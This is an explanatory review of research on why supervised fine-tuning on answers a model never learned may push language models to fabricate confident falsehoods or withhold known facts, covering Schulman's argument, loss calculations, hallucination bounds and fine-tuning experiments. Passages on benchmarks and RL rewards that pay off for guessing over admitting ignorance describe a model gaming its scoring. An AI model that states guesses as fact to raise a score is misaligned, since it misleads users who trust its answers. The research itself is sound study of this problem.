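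Doubt is more useful in some settings than in others. Kim and colleagues note that self-distillation made answers to chemistry questions shorter and more accurate. The questions were of only six main types, so the model could learn a direct method for each. Kaur and colleagues found small gains in models trained to follow instructions without long reasoning.

A student may improve without learning anything from a solution that only its teacher sees. In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with its long reasoning mode switched off. Its average on four math benchmarks rose from 35.6 to 59.5 percent when the teacher saw the correct solution, and to 67.6 percent when the teacher saw the solution to a different problem. With a teacher in reasoning mode, the student reached 59.4 percent if the teacher saw the solution and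 60.3 percent if it didn't. The student's predictions had moved more toward those of the base model's reasoning mode than toward anything the solution contributed. But much of the similarity to reasoning mode also appeared when the researchers compared the student with a teacher given a different problem, so it doesn't show where the gains came from.

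## Why might training on correct answers teach a model to make things up?

Demonstrators can know more than the model even without seeing a hidden solution. A contractor who has seen a film, or has just looked it up, writes down its title, and nobody checks whether the base model ever learned it. In a public lecture at Berkeley on April 19, 2023 (Berkeley News, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*), OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that such answers can teach a model to make things up even if every one of them is true. The news site The Decoder summarized the talk, and Goldberg (2023) explained the reasoning at greater length in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*.

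The argument concerns fabrication, meaning a specific, confident and false answer to a question the model can't answer. It has five steps:

1. In pre-training, the model learns many facts and misses many others. Schulman pictured the result as a knowledge graph, a network of things and the relations between them, which might link *Star Wars* to science fiction.
2. Fine-tuning teaches the model to turn this knowledge into answers. If the link is already there, an example that gives the genre of *Star Wars* as "Sci-Fi" adds no fact. The model learns to output what it knows.
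3. A contractor also asks for the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo and gives the correct answer, "Solo". Suppose the base model never learned of this film, which makes the question an unfamiliar example.
4. Training raises the probability of "Solo" anyway. The network may memorize this one pair, which Goldberg considers harmless but not very useful. Or it may learn something that carries over to other questions, namely to produce a definite title whether or not it knows one.
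5. When a user asks about another film the model doesn't know, it gives a plausible title, which is probably false.

Contractors can't avoid step 3 by being careful, because they don't know which facts the model has learned. One of Goldberg's readers asked how a model could learn to lie from a true answer. "Solo" is a true answer, but if the model has never learned of the film, nothing it has learned favors that title over many others.

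The steps also assume that the network has some internal sign of whether it knows an answer, and that unfamiliar examples train it to ignore that sign. Without such a sign, no training could teach a model when to admit ignorance. According to The Decoder, Schulman thought that models do seem able to estimate whether they know an answer, at least for simple questions.

Goldberg says that the argument "provably holds", but step 4 is unproven. The log loss falls whether the network memorizes the pair or learns a general habit, and experiments would have to show how much it does of each. Leaving out unfamiliar examples might not be enough to stop fabrication. A model trained only on questions it can answer would no longer be trained to fabricate, but it would never see anyone admit ignorance, so it could still learn to answer everything.

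### The cost of saying "I don't know"

Suppose a question asks when a small theater opened, and the demonstrator has looked up the year. The model considers four years possible, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Assume that these probabilities are accurate, so that over many such questions the first choice is right 40 percent of the time. The year is information that only the demonstrator has, so the model does best by matching the probabilities of what the demonstrator might write. Its expected loss is then

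− (0.4 log 0.4 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 1.28

in nats, the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural. Now move 20 percent of the probability to "I don't know". The four years keep 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08, and the loss on each rises by −log 0.8, or 0.22, for a total of 1.50. The demonstrators looked up the year and never write "I don't know", so any probability given to those words is wasted. Training therefore removes them.

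A model that samples years according to the four probabilities is right 30 percent of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²). At a temperature near zero, it always gives the most likely year and is right 40 percent of the time. In both cases it states the year without hedging, as a demonstrator who had just read it in an archive would.

A user who asks once sees a single year with no sign of doubt, even though the model's probabilities still reflect its uncertainty. Asking the question fifty times would reveal that uncertainty in the spread of answers.

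### Withholding what the model knows

Adding demonstrations of "I don't know" doesn't solve the problem if they reflect the contractors' ignorance. If contractors give this answer to 20 percent of film questions, and the model can't predict which films they haven't seen, it learns to say "I don't know" 20 percent of the time, even about films it knows. The Decoder reports that Schulman warned that training can also cause this opposite problem, making a model withhold information.

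Goldberg applies both halves of the argument to distillation. Suppose the teacher knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions and admits ignorance on the other 20, while the student knows 60 percent of the answers in each group. The student trains on 32 answers it doesn't know, which push it to fabricate. It also trains on 12 admissions of ignorance for questions it can answer, which push it to withhold what it knows. The other 56 examples match the student's knowledge. Real teachers and students learn from similar text and tend to know the same things, so the mismatch would usually be smaller.

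### Does fine-tuning store the fact instead?

Some of Goldberg's readers objected to step 4. One argued that Schulman's account fits only fine-tuning that changes just a network's last few layers, and that training all the parameters can add "Solo" to the model's knowledge just as pre-training would. Another noted that training on the example makes the model more likely to answer "Solo" the next time someone asks, which is what the developer wants.

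Full fine-tuning can store new facts. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained all the parameters of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 8,000 questions it could answer and 8,000 it couldn't. After training, it correctly answered 94.6 percent of the questions it couldn't answer before. But in the first one or two passes over the data it mainly learned the question format, and it learned most of the new facts later. A typical SFT run of one or two passes may therefore end before the model has stored many new facts, although the speed depends on the learning rate and the data. InstructGPT's SFT stage made 16 passes, which gave the model more time to store them.

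Storing a fact also doesn't prevent the network from learning a habit. Until it has memorized "Solo", every training pass pushes it to make that answer more likely through whatever changes to its weights will help, and some of those changes affect its answers to other questions. Once it has memorized the answer, it still has no information about the next unfamiliar film. The objection would defeat the argument only if the network stored each fact so quickly and so separately that nothing else changed. But Kaplan and colleagues found that the model lost some facts it had stored before.

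The first reader also took it for granted that pre-training doesn't teach a model to make things up. That is doubtful.

### Errors that come before fine-tuning

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that base models produce falsehoods for statistical reasons, even if their training text contains none. They asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

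Their proof compares writing statements with judging them. Any language model can serve as a judge that accepts a statement if the model's probability for it is above a certain threshold. Test this judge on a mixture of half true statements and half plausible falsehoods picked at random. The share of falsehoods in the model's own writing then satisfies

error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − V/E − δ

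where V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures miscalibration. More precisely, δ is the difference between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often the training text contains them. The log loss keeps δ small, because if there were a large difference, the model could lower its loss just by scaling those probabilities up or down. So a calibrated model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will write false ones.

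For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the bound depends on how many of them appear only once in the training text. Suppose the text contains 100 million birthday statements, and 20 percent of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20 percent of new birthday statements would then be about people whose birthday isn't in the text. A model that writes about birthdays as often as people do must guess in those cases, and a random date is almost always wrong. With 364 wrong dates per person, the paper's exact bound is about 18 percent false statements, minus δ. The correction terms are much larger for small datasets, and with only 10,000 statements the bound would be uninformative.

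The result also holds when the training text sometimes says "I don't know". A model that always gave that answer would make no errors, but it would no longer match its training text. Kalai and colleagues therefore don't consider fabrication inevitable. A program could avoid it by looking up answers in a database and answering "I don't know" when it found none.

SFT therefore deserves less of the blame, since a developer who finds fabrications in a chat model can't attribute them to the demonstrations without also testing the base model. But this doesn't refute Schulman. The theorem applies to any training distribution of valid answers, so it also applies to a model that closely imitates truthful demonstrators, and the four years are an example of the same pressure on a single question. We also can't tell from a lower bound on errors whether SFT makes them more or less common than in the base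 model.

### The InstructGPT figures

Another of Goldberg's readers cited evidence that SFT makes invented information less common. Contractors marked whether models had invented information in responses to prompts from OpenAI's customers. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives rates of 41.4 percent for the base model GPT-3, 7.8 percent after SFT, and 17.2 percent for InstructGPT, which was also trained with RL. Ouyang and colleagues put InstructGPT's rate at 21 percent in their paper. By either figure, the model trained with SFT alone invented information less often than InstructGPT, the reverse of what Schulman's argument seems to predict.

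The contractors recorded this only for closed-domain tasks such as summarization, where an answer should contain nothing that isn't in the prompt. On such tasks the demonstrator and the model read the same text, so the model isn't missing facts that it would have to invent. Goldberg limits the argument to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge, and expects SFT to work very well when the source text is in the prompt. The low rate after SFT therefore fits the argument, but the higher rate after RL is still evidence against any claim that RL reduces invention in general.

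The figures also combine models of three sizes, because there were too few ratings to compare each size separately. One reader read a chart in the paper's appendix as showing that SFT beat RL only at the largest size, and only slightly. That is hard to reconcile with a combined gap of more than nine points, unless the ratings were spread very unevenly across sizes.

Ouyang and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with no source text. The table gives the share of answers that automatic graders judged both true and informative.

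| Model | 1.3 billion parameters | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 19.3% | 18.6% | 25.1% |
| After SFT | 26.7% | 25.3% | 27.1% |
| InstructGPT, after RL | 28.5% | 46.4% | 68.9% |

At the two larger sizes, RL helped far more than SFT. But if true answers count even when they are uninformative, SFT alone raised the largest model's share of true answers from 28.4 percent to 51.5 percent. After SFT, about 24 percent of its answers were true but uninformative, a category that includes declining to comment, compared with about 3 percent for GPT-3. So SFT led this model to give fewer false answers, mostly by making it less informative. This is evidence against the claim that SFT always increases false answers.

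However, it is weak evidence about the Han Solo case, where the model has no answer because it has never come across the film. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common myths, so a model may have learned a popular wrong answer to them.

### Would RL teach honesty?

Goldberg concludes that developers must use RL for questions about facts. The contractor's answer "Solo" can stay in the dataset, but as a reference for grading. The model writes its own answer, a second model compares the two, and an invented title gets a low score. Over many questions, the model is then rewarded for making things up only as often as its guesses are right.

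Whether that is enough to discourage guessing depends on the scores. On the question about the theater, the model's best guess is right 40 percent of the time. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.4 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so RL teaches the model to guess. Declining scores higher under Beam's reward, which gives half a point for it. Declining also scores higher if it earns 0 and a wrong answer loses a point, because guessing then averages −0.2.

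In the general rule Kalai and colleagues give, a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right exceeds t. They propose stating t in the prompt to make the required confidence explicit. Nine of ten widely used benchmarks they examined score answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for saying "I don't know". Using RL to raise such scores trains the model to guess, much as SFT might.

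RL can reinforce only answers the model already gives, so Schulman and Goldberg both want SFT to first teach the model to sometimes admit ignorance, and RL to then teach it when to do so. Goldberg adds that models might then say "I don't know" too often. Schulman also acknowledges that human raters can't always check a claim, so their approval partly measures "what's convincing, what sounds right".

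### Predictions that experiments can check

Kaplan and colleagues contrast Schulman's explanation with two others, in which training on new facts makes a model worse at old ones. The statistical argument about base models is a fourth explanation. Each predicts that different answers will be wrong.

| Explanation | Where false answers should appear | What their number should depend on |
|---|---|---|
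| SFT teaches a habit of answering | Questions the model can't answer, and perhaps some it can | How many unfamiliar examples it trains on, whatever they are about |
| New facts interfere with similar old ones | Questions the model used to answer correctly about similar things | How closely the new facts resemble the old ones |
| New facts use up limited capacity | Questions of all kinds that the model used to answer correctly | How many new facts it stores |
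| The errors come from pre-training | Rare facts, already in the base model | How often the fact appeared in pre-training text |

An experiment has to count fabrications separately from factual forgetting, which is when a model wrongly answers a question it answered correctly before fine-tuning. Counting only wrong answers would mix the two.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) makes the first prediction more specific. When a model can't answer a question, it should give the kind of answer its unfamiliar training examples had. If developers relabel only those examples "I don't know", the model should start to abstain on other unfamiliar questions while still answering familiar ones. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) also tries this relabeling. But less forgetting wouldn't show which explanation is right, because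 relabeling removes both the new fact and the practice in answering.

A better test to separate habit from interference would keep the answers the same and change the names in the questions. One model could learn the locations of invented towns with realistic names, and another could learn the same locations for places named by random codes. Both would get equal practice at answering questions whose answers they don't know. If SFT teaches a habit, the two models should do equally badly afterwards, but if new facts interfere with similar old ones, the model trained on realistic names should do worse.

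Schulman's prediction about distillation can also be tested. According to The Decoder, he expected a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers to make things up more often, because it has less knowledge than ChatGPT. If the reverse argument also holds, a model trained on the answers of a less knowledgeable model should decline questions it could have answered.

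## Do experiments find that unfamiliar answers cause false ones?

Researchers test Schulman's argument by fine-tuning copies of one base model on datasets that differ in how many of the answers the model could already give. Nobody has a list of the facts a model learned in pre-training, so they first have to question the model to find out which answers it can give.

### Sorting questions by what a model knows

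Gekhman, Yona and colleagues ran one such experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and short questions generated from the public database Wikidata, such as where a town is or who founded a company. They asked the model each question using ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples of the same kind of question. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, for a total of 170 per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories.

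| Category | Rule | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most likely answer is right with all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | The most likely answer is right with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | The most likely answer is never right, but a sampled answer sometimes is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
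| Unknown | No answer is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

Questions in the last category are the unfamiliar examples. The sorting isn't perfect, because a model may know an answer but word it differently, and the automatic check then counts it as wrong. The researchers read 100 answers that had failed the check and found that 90 were wrong. Results after fine-tuning also support the category, since no model trained on a single category got more than 3.2 percent of the unknown test questions right.

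### Slow to learn, harmful once learned

Every training set contained 6,142 questions with correct answers, and only the share unknown to the model varied, from none to all. The researchers trained each model for 50 passes through the data, long enough to learn every answer. They noted when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes. Keeping the model from that point is called early stopping.

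The more unknown examples a training set had, the lower the model's test accuracy, however long training lasted. But each unknown example had replaced a known one, so accuracy might have fallen only because the model had fewer known examples to learn from. To test this, the researchers deleted the unknown examples and trained only on the known ones that remained. With early stopping, this made almost no difference, so the unknown examples had been close to neutral. After 50 passes through the data, models trained with unknown examples did clearly worse than models trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of unknown examples.

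The timing of the harm matches the order in which the model learns. At its peak, it had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. The researchers measured the relationship with a linear regression on results from every pass of every run:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 K − 8.3 U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. The equation accounts for 86 percent of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86). For a training set that is half unknown, it predicts an accuracy of 40.6 percent once the model has learned all the known examples, and 36.4 percent once it has learned the unknown ones too.

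The regression alone doesn't prove that learning unknown facts causes the drop in accuracy. Models learn those facts late, so U also rises with the length of training. The runs without unknown examples are better evidence, because those models lost very little accuracy between early stopping and the fiftieth pass.

The researchers also trained models in which each model saw only a single category. The table compares the maybe-known set, which gave the best results overall, with the all-unknown set.

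| Test questions | Maybe-known set, early stopping | Maybe-known set, 50 passes | Unknown set, early stopping | Unknown set, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6% | 43.2% | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Highly known | 98.4% | 97.5% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Maybe known | 69.9% | 68.2% | 52.9% | 36.6% |
| Weakly known | 12.1% | 12.9% | 6.5% | 12.2% |
| Unknown | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 3.2% |

With long training on unknown facts, overall accuracy fell from 37.5 to 25.8 percent. On questions that the base model had answered correctly with every prompt, it fell from 95.6 to 55.8 percent. Training only on highly known facts didn't give the best accuracy either. It reached only 40.5 percent with early stopping, mainly because the model did worse on the maybe-known questions.

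The harm also spread to seven kinds of questions that were not in the training data. A model trained on the locations of unfamiliar places, for example, also got worse at naming company founders. Accuracy fell by up to 6 points on these seven kinds of questions and by up to 14 on the kinds in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues see this as a sign that the model learns to give answers that aren't based on what it knows, although new facts that interfere with old ones might have a similar effect.

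### What the accuracy figure measures

The paper uses test accuracy as a stand-in for hallucination. No subject or answer appears in both the training and the test questions, so fine-tuning can't supply the answers to unknown test questions, and every model gets nearly all of those wrong. Differences between models must therefore come from questions the base model could answer, and a lower score means the model forgot more facts.

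The error in Schulman's example is slightly different, because the user asks about a film the model has never learned of. Unless the training data included "I don't know", the fine-tuned models answered every test question, including the unknown ones. They therefore fabricated answers to those questions at close to the maximum rate, with or without unfamiliar examples in the training data. The experiment shows that learning unfamiliar answers makes a model say false things about subjects it used to know, but it can't show whether doing so also makes the model fabricate more about subjects it never knew.

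Another of the team's experiments tests that question more directly. In the training set that was half unknown, they replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model then answered 58.7 percent of test questions and was right on 61.8 percent of those. It therefore answered 22 percent of all the questions falsely and 36 percent correctly, compared with 57 and 43 percent for the model trained on the original answers. Long training also harmed the relabeled model less. After 50 passes, it was still right on 61.8 percent of the questions it answered, though it answered slightly fewer.

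### The blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues studied what models say when they don't know an answer. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, they propose that a model faced with unfamiliar training examples learns one guess that suits all of them. It can't get these answers from what it learned in pre-training, but it can still lower its loss by learning which answers such examples tend to have. The best it can do without using the question is

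P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar examples. P is a probability distribution over answers that stays the same for every question, L is the loss, and sᵢ is the target answer or reward function for the i-th example. With the log loss, the best P gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the unfamiliar examples, so if a tenth of those answers are "1970", the guess is "1970" a tenth of the time. The researchers call this an intelligent "blind guess" and predict that the model will use it whenever a user asks something unfamiliar.

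One experiment fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B, a base model from Meta, on exam questions with four options, A to D. In the first model's training set, the correct letters were spread evenly. In the second's, they were spread evenly for familiar questions, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models favored the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even spread over the four letters, while the second model's approached half B and half C, even when the right answer was A or D.

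Both models had the same pre-training and familiar examples, so the preference for B and C must have come from the unfamiliar examples. But "unfamiliar" has a looser meaning here than in the PaLM experiment. It covers any question where the base model gave the right letter a probability below about 70 percent, so the model may have partly known many of the answers.

### Where the "I don't know" answers go

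The group's second test used trivia questions without answer options. The researchers counted a question as unfamiliar if more than six of the base model's 12 sampled answers were wrong. They compared three training sets. The first had the true answer to every question. The second had "I don't know" as the answer to every unfamiliar question. The third had the same number of "I don't know" answers, spread over the questions at random.

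On familiar questions, the models trained on the first two sets mostly answered correctly. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained only on true answers gave more false answers, while the model trained with targeted "I don't know" answers abstained more often. The model trained on the random version abstained about equally often whether or not it knew the answer.

The random version is a control that rules out a simpler explanation, that a model abstains more just because it has seen more examples of abstention. Suppose 400 of 1,000 training questions are unfamiliar. The targeted set has "I don't know" on exactly those 400. The random set also has 400 such answers, but about 240 are on familiar questions and 160 on unfamiliar ones. A model that learned only how often to abstain would abstain 40 percent of the time after training on either set. The two models behaved differently,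 so the one trained on the targeted set must have learned when to abstain. It could do that only if something inside the network already distinguished familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, as Schulman's argument requires.

The random version also resembles data from contractors who write "I don't know" when they don't know the answer themselves. It led to both problems Schulman warned of, fabrication and withheld answers.

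This experiment is closer to Schulman's example than the PaLM experiment is, because it measures how the model responds to questions it can't answer. It shows that unfamiliar examples determine what kind of answer a model gives when it doesn't know the right one. A later version of the paper, published in 2025, reports the same pattern in Mistral 7B, a base model from another company. But all three training sets contain the unfamiliar questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model trained only on familiar questions would fabricate less.

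### Rewards and graders

The blind-guess formula also covers RL, where the best guess is the response with the highest average reward on unfamiliar questions. Kang, Wallace and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. Abstaining also lost 3 points in one version, and scored 0 in the other. A model with probability p of being right averages 5p − 3 points if it answers. With four options and no knowledge, guessing averages −1.75 points, which is better than abstaining in the first version but worse in the second.

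As questions became less familiar, the trained models guessed more under the first reward and abstained more under the second. This supports the warning that RL reduces fabrication only if the scores discourage it. Before RL, the researchers had used SFT to make the models abstain on 40 or 50 percent of questions, so that RL had some abstentions to reinforce.

Reward models trained to judge whether an answer was correct had the same weakness. When all the unfamiliar answers in the training data were correct, the reward model tended to accept any unfamiliar answer, and when they were all false, it tended to reject them.

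This matters for long answers, which developers often can't check fact by fact. For biographies and plot summaries, the researchers trained one Llama reward model on answers from GPT-3.5, which could contain true facts that Llama had never learned. It scored answers about obscure subjects far too highly. A second reward model, trained on Llama's own answers, avoided this error because unfamiliar claims in those answers were usually false. RL with the second reward model produced fewer false claims than either SFT or RL with the first, and about as many true ones. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, a puppet show, the SFT model invented a story about a furry yellow dog, while the model trained with the second reward model wrote only that it was a series of short films with puppets.

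### Facts the model has barely learned

A fine-tuning example can cause harm even if its answer was in the pre-training text. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) first showed this in a simulation where every fact appeared in pre-training, some often and some rarely. Fine-tuning on the most common facts gave about 10 percent better accuracy than fine-tuning on the rarest. The gap shrank with longer pre-training, which gave the model more chances to learn the rare facts.

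They then ran a controlled test with a real model. They collected questions about countries, sports and occupations whose answers were always "USA", "soccer" or "actor", and split them into one half about popular subjects, such as the carmaker Chrysler, and another about little-known places and people. Both halves had the same three kinds of question and the same three answers. The test questions all had other answers, so a model couldn't get them right by repeating those three. The model trained on popular subjects got 44.5 percent right, and the one trained on obscure subjects got 37.4 percent.

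The obscure examples still helped, since the base model got only 20.1 percent right when prompted without examples. True but obscure answers can teach a model the format of the task.

Ghosal and colleagues think obscure examples teach the model to rely on the type of question rather than the name in it. If the model is asked for the occupation of someone it knows nothing about, it can still lower its loss by learning that "actor" is a common occupation. They prove that this can happen in a single-layer network, where the answer depends on how much the model attends to the name.

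A simplified calculation shows why fine-tuning can affect some facts more than others. Let a be the share of attention on the name, with the rest on the type of question. Suppose the question type favors "actor" over "novelist" by 3 points, while a famous novelist's name favors "novelist" by 10 points and an obscure novelist's name by 3. The model answers correctly if a times the name's points exceeds (1 − a) times 3. At a = 0.6, it gets both novelists right. If fine-tuning lowers a to 0.4, it still gets the famous one right, by 4 to 1.8, but gets the obscure one wrong, by 1.2 to 1.8. The model still stores the fact that the obscure person is a novelist, but it answers "actor".

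The results fit this account. The two models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions, and the gap appeared on less popular ones. In Llama, training on obscure subjects also reduced attention to the subject's name.

### Newer models

The PaLM experiment used a single model from 2023, and others might behave differently. Kaplan and colleagues repeated it with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. All their test questions were highly known, so every new error meant the model had forgotten an answer. The smallest model's test accuracy peaked at 93 percent in the first one or two passes through the training data, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 new facts. A copy trained without the new facts finished at 95.8 percent. The other models showed the same pattern, and a smaller drop appeared with ordinary instruction data.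 Kaplan and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to interference between similar facts, not to a habit of guessing.

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoided having to guess what a model knows by inventing 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short biographies of 2,000 of these people and left the other 1,000 unknown to the model. They kept half of the 2,000 known people for the test. Then they fine-tuned the model for three passes on questions about all four attributes, replacing the known people with unknown ones for a single attribute in each run.

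When the model was fine-tuned on the birth years of unknown people, its accuracy on the birth years of known people fell from 54.9 to 25.2 percent. Accuracy also fell by more than half for each of the other attributes. On Wikidata questions about real facts, unrelated to the invented people, accuracy fell from 19.9 percent to between 14.3 and 17.9 percent. In a version of the experiment that used real facts, accuracy similarly fell by 36.9 points on the affected kind of question and by 6.9 points on a general test. The team also checked its main findings on models from Meta and Alibaba with up to 32 billion parameters.

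Known examples of the same kind gave considerable protection. When the researchers replaced only some of the known people for an attribute with unknown ones, accuracy fell slowly until unknown people made up most of the examples. When they deleted the remaining known examples, even a small number of unknown ones did severe damage. Ghosal and colleagues had seen something similar with real facts. Training on a random half of the data worked almost as well as training on the most popular half. A dataset with a small overall share of unfamiliar answers may therefore still do harm if they are its only examples on a topic such as drug doses.

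The harm also depended more on the wording of questions than on their meaning. Dang and colleagues trained models on reasoning tasks about unknown people, which lowered accuracy on the same tasks about known people by 25.6 points. Accuracy fell by 16.6 points on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, such as whether a birth year is even instead of odd, but by only 6.7 points on questions with the same meaning in different words.

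They also found that training on unknown people reduced models' attention to names. When they penalized changes in the model's attention outputs during fine-tuning, accuracy on the affected attribute fell much less. This supports the mechanism Ghosal and colleagues proposed, although the penalty may also limit other kinds of change.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the largest models in this line of work in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*. They fine-tuned five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on questions about places. They sorted the questions into five levels by how often the base model completed the fact correctly, and trained for a single pass. Llama 3 8B scored 45.5 percent after training on 1,920 examples that it had never completed correctly, and 57.5 percent after training on examples of middling familiarity. For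 the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were 40.8 and 54.9 percent. Although larger models store more facts, this one was no less sensitive to unfamiliar examples.

Adding more unfamiliar examples made the 8-billion-parameter model worse, which suggests that they are harmful and not just less helpful than familiar ones. The model scored almost 9 points lower with 1,920 examples that it never got right than with only 240.

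*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports similar damage in an artificial recall task, where fine-tuning a model on new individuals quickly corrupted what it had stored about earlier ones. It also finds that models begin giving false answers at the same time as they acquire knowledge. This fits the argument that some fabrication comes from how models learn facts, before they imitate any demonstrator.

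### How far the causal claim reaches

The evidence that unfamiliar answers cause factual forgetting is strong. Researchers chose which facts each copy of a model would learn, kept the other training settings the same, and found the same effect in models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. The evidence that unfamiliar examples determine what a model says when it doesn't know the answer is also causal, but it comes mainly from two models with 7 billion parameters.

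Most of the test questions asked for a single name, place, date or letter and came without a source text. The experiments started from base models and, apart from the RL runs, measured the effect right after SFT. They don't show how much of the effect remains in a current chat model that has gone through long RL, or in one that reasons at length before it answers.

Early stopping limits forgetting, but the number of passes doesn't reliably show when to stop. Gekhman and colleagues updated the model's parameters once every 128 examples, so their best models took about 240 to 480 updates over 5 to 10 passes. Ye and colleagues updated theirs every 8 examples, so a single pass over 1,920 examples took 240 updates, about as many as five passes took in the first study. To decide when to stop, a developer would have to track accuracy on known facts during training, which is harder when a dataset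 mixes many tasks that peak at different times.

Early stopping also doesn't remove all the harm. Ghosal and colleagues tuned the stopping point separately for each training set and still found that adding less familiar examples lowered accuracy. On history exam questions, Llama scored 61.4 percent after training on the most familiar examples and 58.8 percent after training on all of them. Stopping early doesn't teach a model to abstain either. At its peak accuracy, the PaLM model trained on the half-unknown set still answered every test question.

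## Is the cause a habit of guessing or damage to stored facts?

Training on unfamiliar answers makes a model fail questions it used to answer correctly, but these failures don't show what changed inside the network. Kaplan and colleagues tested three explanations: a copied habit of answering, limited capacity, and interference between similar facts. Only interference clearly predicts that the harm depends on how closely the new facts resemble the old ones.

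### City-like names and random codes

To separate these explanations, the researchers taught copies of Qwen 2.5-1.5B to match invented places with countries. Some copies learned place names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others learned random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question wording, countries and training settings were the same for all copies. Every copy learned all its new facts, so all had equal practice at giving answers that were new to them.

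Training on a million new facts with city-like names lowered accuracy by 39 points on familiar questions left out of training. When the names were codes, the drop was between 0 and 4 points at every size from a thousand facts to a million. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented ones or codes made little difference. Accuracy still fell by 38 to 41 points with city-like names and by about 4 with coded names.

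A simple shortage of room can't explain this, because a million coded facts also have to be stored. To test whether the degree of similarity matters, the researchers replaced one or two pieces of each city-like name with pieces of codes. They measured how closely the base model's internal representations of the names resembled those of real cities, then taught the model 10,000 facts of each kind.

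| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities before fine-tuning | Loss on familiar questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is good evidence against a habit of guessing regardless of subject. It is weaker evidence against guessing habits in general, because a network could learn to guess only when a name looks like a code and treat real names as before. A guessing habit that spreads to similar names would produce much the same series.

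### How Bergadena can change the answer for Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain the interference with a simplified model of memory. Each subject x has a vector kₓ, its key, and each answer y has a vector u_y. The memory is a matrix W, the sum of u kᵀ over all stored pairs of answer and subject. When someone asks about x, the score of answer y is

s(y, x) = u_yᵀ W kₓ

and the model gives the answer with the highest score. Training on a new fact, with subject j and answer a, adds another such product to W. For an old subject h, the score of answer y then changes by

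η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

η is the learning rate, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets are inner products, which measure how much two vectors point the same way. The first inner product depends only on the answers. The second is the overlap between the two subjects, which determines how much of the change reaches the old fact.

Suppose that learning "Bergadena is in Greece" raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 6 points. If Milan's key has an overlap of 0.6 with Bergadena's, Greece's score for Milan also rises by 3.6 points. If Italy was 3 points ahead of Greece for Milan and its score doesn't change, the model now places Milan in Greece. If the overlap were 0.1, Greece would gain only 0.6 points for Milan, and Italy would stay ahead.

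With many new facts, the pushes toward different countries partly cancel. What remains is a random disturbance, and the probability of forgetting the old fact is roughly

g(m / (η √(S/d)))

where g is a decreasing function, m is the lead of the correct answer before fine-tuning, and d is the number of dimensions of the vectors. S is the number of new facts times their mean squared overlap with the old subject. A hundred times as many facts therefore makes the disturbance ten times as large.

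The formula also predicts that facts with a small lead are easier to lose. Consistent with this, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by about 21 points on questions that the base model had answered correctly with only some prompts, compared with 13 points on questions it had answered correctly with every prompt. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

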